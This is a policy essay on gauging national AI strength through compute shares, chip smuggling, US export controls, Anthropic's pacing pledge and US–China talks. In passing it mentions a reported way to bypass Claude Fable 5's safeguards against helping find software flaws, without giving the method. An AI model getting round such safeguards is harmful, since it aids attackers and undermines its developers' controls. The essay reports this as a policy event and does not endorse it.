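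On the physical view, governments should track robots, machine tools and electricity. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States. Binder adds that a small country with automated factories could field more firepower than a populous country without them, and that many countries have enough raw materials. Governments might then have to watch countries they now consider too small to matter. They could also license exports of machine tools and pay factories to keep spare munitions lines.

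A narrow technical lead is harder to monitor because the most important models may not be on sale. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One would require AI companies to host outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. The others cover risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the overall pace of progress. Evaluators could see what Anthropic redacted from METR's public assessment, but American evaluators would learn nothing about a laboratory in China.

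People who stress organization would watch military exercises to see how many staff a headquarters needs and how soon new software reaches ordinary units. Rivals hide much of this, and a staged demonstration can make an army look more capable than it is. This view mostly implies rules for a government's own forces, for example on how they test software and which decisions a person must approve.

### What shares of AI compute measure

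The best-known proposed replacement for GDP is a count of AI compute, the computing power of AI chips. According to The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*, Morgan Stanley analysts call a country's AI resources its "Gross Domestic Intelligence" (GDI). GDI covers chips, networking equipment and data centers, and the analysts suggest investors may use it to compare nations.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips made in China. China had about 18 percent of the chips, so its average chip provided about half as much compute as the average chip elsewhere. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News (2026).

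These shares are fairly easy to estimate because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and customs records show where the chips go next. The main gap in those records is smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. Its figures imply that China got about 1.2 million more by legal purchase or domestic production. China's total could therefore be from 1.5 million to 2.8 million, not counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

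A government can also limit its own share of computing power. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling, which is equivalent to 660,000 H100s. An analyst who counted only working data centers would miss these chips, though China could presumably put them to use within months.

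Even accurate shares are a poor guide to who can use the chips. In the ranking that accompanied GDI, Norway came ahead of Japan, presumably because cheap hydropower attracts data centers, yet few people would call Norway the stronger power. Epoch AI's data tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and most leading AI developers rent theirs. Much of the world's compute probably goes to work other than AI research, so a country's total does not measure its capacity for that research.

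A country can also have a large stock of chips without being able to replace them. Stanford HAI (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war over Taiwan could leave the United States with most of the world's compute but no way to replace chips that fail. The war would probably hurt China more, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

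### How countries and companies could game other indicators

The table compares compute shares with four other candidates.

| Indicator | What it captures | Ease of observation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute | How much AI a country can train and run | Fairly easy, except for smuggled and rented chips | Companies can hold or rent chips abroad |
| Robot stock | Potential for automated production | Fairly easy, from industry sales | Subsidized factories can buy robots and leave them idle |
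| Munitions capacity | How fast a country can replace what it fires | Mixed, since satellites see buildings but not supplies of explosives | Governments can announce capacity they cannot supply |
| Share of research led by AI | How fast a technical lead might grow | Hard, because companies hold the records | Companies can redefine tasks |
| RAND's feedback measures | Whether an economic lead is feeding on itself | Easy for investment, hard for learning | Companies can buy chips they barely use |

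The share of research led by AI is the easiest measure to manipulate. Suppose a law requires inspections once AI leads 30 percent of a company's research tasks, and AI leads 32 of one company's 100 tasks. If the company starts recording 20 human approvals as separate tasks, AI leads 32 of 120 tasks, or 27 percent, although the work hasn't changed. A company trying to impress investors would instead want to raise the share. Inspectors could reduce the problem by fixing the list of tasks in advance, or by measuring how much longer the research takes without AI.

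RAND's measures are the growth in AI use, the intensity of investment in hardware, and how much a model improves because people use it. Improvement from use is the hardest to observe, since models also improve for other reasons. In RAND's simulations, leads from an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and other leads took longer. Sytsma therefore wants governments to look for signs that the feedback is strengthening, and warns that waiting for certainty also has drawbacks. But these measures concern economic dominance, and a discovery in codebreaking could matter strategically without changing any of them.

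### American controls on chips

The United States tries to slow China's AI by restricting its access to chips, though it has both loosened and tightened the restrictions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some chips to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. In May, the bureau confirmed that Chinese companies need a license wherever they are located.

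A stricter rule took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by a law firm, describes the main changes:

- A seller needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies, anywhere in the world.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license, with an exception for many American-owned users.
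- The government formally dropped a January 2025 control on exporting the weights of AI models.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. The rule combines the totals of sites that work together as a single system, so an operator might try to spread its Chinese customers across separate sites, each below the limit. According to AIAIAI.FYI (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them abroad.

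Chip controls mainly affect technical leads in AI, since chips limit how fast a country can train new models and how many copies it can run. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. A lead that long might matter for drones as well as software. The controls have little effect on China's factories, shipyards or military organization, and they cannot take back an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

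RAND's simulations are a poor guide to whether these controls will work, because they model a follower restricting the leader, and the United States is the leader. China's controls on critical minerals, which American chip companies need, are closer to what RAND modeled.

### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem narrow.

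The department withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

The order restricted access to the kind of AI ability that converts into force fastest. It could keep foreign hackers from using the model, and a permanent version would have prolonged any advantage for those who still had access. But the order lasted only 18 days, while open-weight models trail in hacking by about six months, and it did nothing about similar models elsewhere. Its effect on GDP was probably tiny, so a government that judged the policy by GDP would miss both the danger and the benefit.

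### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, notes that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

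The wait delays research only a little because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 10 percent faster, 14 days of work with the old one would take 12.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets the company back a little over a day. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same wait sets the company back a week. A 90-day wait would set it back about 8 days in the first case and 45 in the second. The wait therefore slows progress most when AI is improving AI fastest, which is when RAND's model suggests that a lead is hardest to stop.

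However, the pledge covers only research on AI, so Anthropic could use a new model to look for weaknesses in encryption on the day the model finished training. The pledge also binds only one company, and outsiders cannot easily check compliance without evaluators inside the company.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown probably requires an international agreement. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Both arguments depend on how long the lead is and what China could do with AI if it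 caught up, neither of which GDP measures.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have started to discuss AI but have published few details. Axios reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents. The two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports that President Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails," and that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

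Such a rule would affect how armies use AI, but not compute, research or factories. It would also be hard to verify. An officer who approves a target after two seconds and one who studies it for ten minutes both count as human involvement, though the first officer's army can fire far more quickly. The incident channel may be more useful at this stage. If criminals used AI to attack a power grid, a quick call could keep one government from blaming the other.

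A deal to limit AI itself would require each side to know what computing power the other had. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses technology that helps regulators locate chips. Location alone does not show whether a chip is running an office assistant or searching for software flaws, so inspectors would also need access to data centers, which neither government is likely to allow easily.

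### When rulers need neither taxpayers nor soldiers

None of these measures limits what a government can do to its own people with AI. Binder warns that full automation could "make every state a petrostate." He argues that governments have answered to citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes and fight. If machines produced the income and did the fighting, rulers could ignore citizens, as some rulers who live on oil revenue already do.

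Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Automated forces might have carried out the attack, depending on who controlled their software.

Binder does not think this outcome is inevitable, because the same machines could build houses and hospitals, and the limits are political. Norway's history supports his view. It was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, putting much of the revenue into a public fund, while Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy and still is. Two countries are limited evidence, but they suggest that such income tends to preserve the existing political system. If so, countries should decide who can command automated forces, and who owns or taxes the machines, before governments stop depending on workers.

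One warning sign would be a fall in the share of public revenue that comes from wages. Individual income and payroll taxes, most of which are paid on wages, now provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. A second warning sign would be police or military units that a few officials could direct without anyone else's cooperation.

Measures of surplus are also dangerous as targets, because a government could raise its score by spending less on its citizens. Once machines did the work, those cuts would no longer reduce output much.

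### The cost of treating civilian AI as strategic

Restrictions on civilian AI can slow growth. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the November rule. That is only about 0.04 percent of American GDP, and some of it may go ahead later. Broader restrictions could cost much more. If they lowered American growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, GDP would be about 1 percent lower after ten years, or about $300 billion a year at the economy's current size.

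Other countries bear some of the burden. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that talk of an arms race hides AI's value as a general-purpose technology and pushes other countries to choose a side. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, so few countries can supply themselves. A Malaysian company now needs a license to get advanced chips for ordinary business, a requirement that many American-owned companies in Malaysia avoid.

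Controls also encourage rivals to build their own industries. Huawei, which the United States has restricted since 2019, is now central to China's AI effort, according to Parekh's account of a New York Times report. So far it is a weak substitute for Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The controls seem to be working for now, though China might eventually develop an industry that the United States cannot restrict.

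The military response could be more dangerous. From outside, a data center that serves office workers looks much like one used to search for weaknesses in a rival's networks. If the United States calls all its data centers strategic assets, China has more reason to prepare to sabotage them and to build up its own forces.

Narrower rules would reduce both problems. Governments could, for example, inspect and restrict unreleased models that are unusually good at hacking while leaving ordinary office software alone. Drawing such a line for robots would be much harder, because a factory that can quickly switch from cars to drones is valuable to both consumers and armies.
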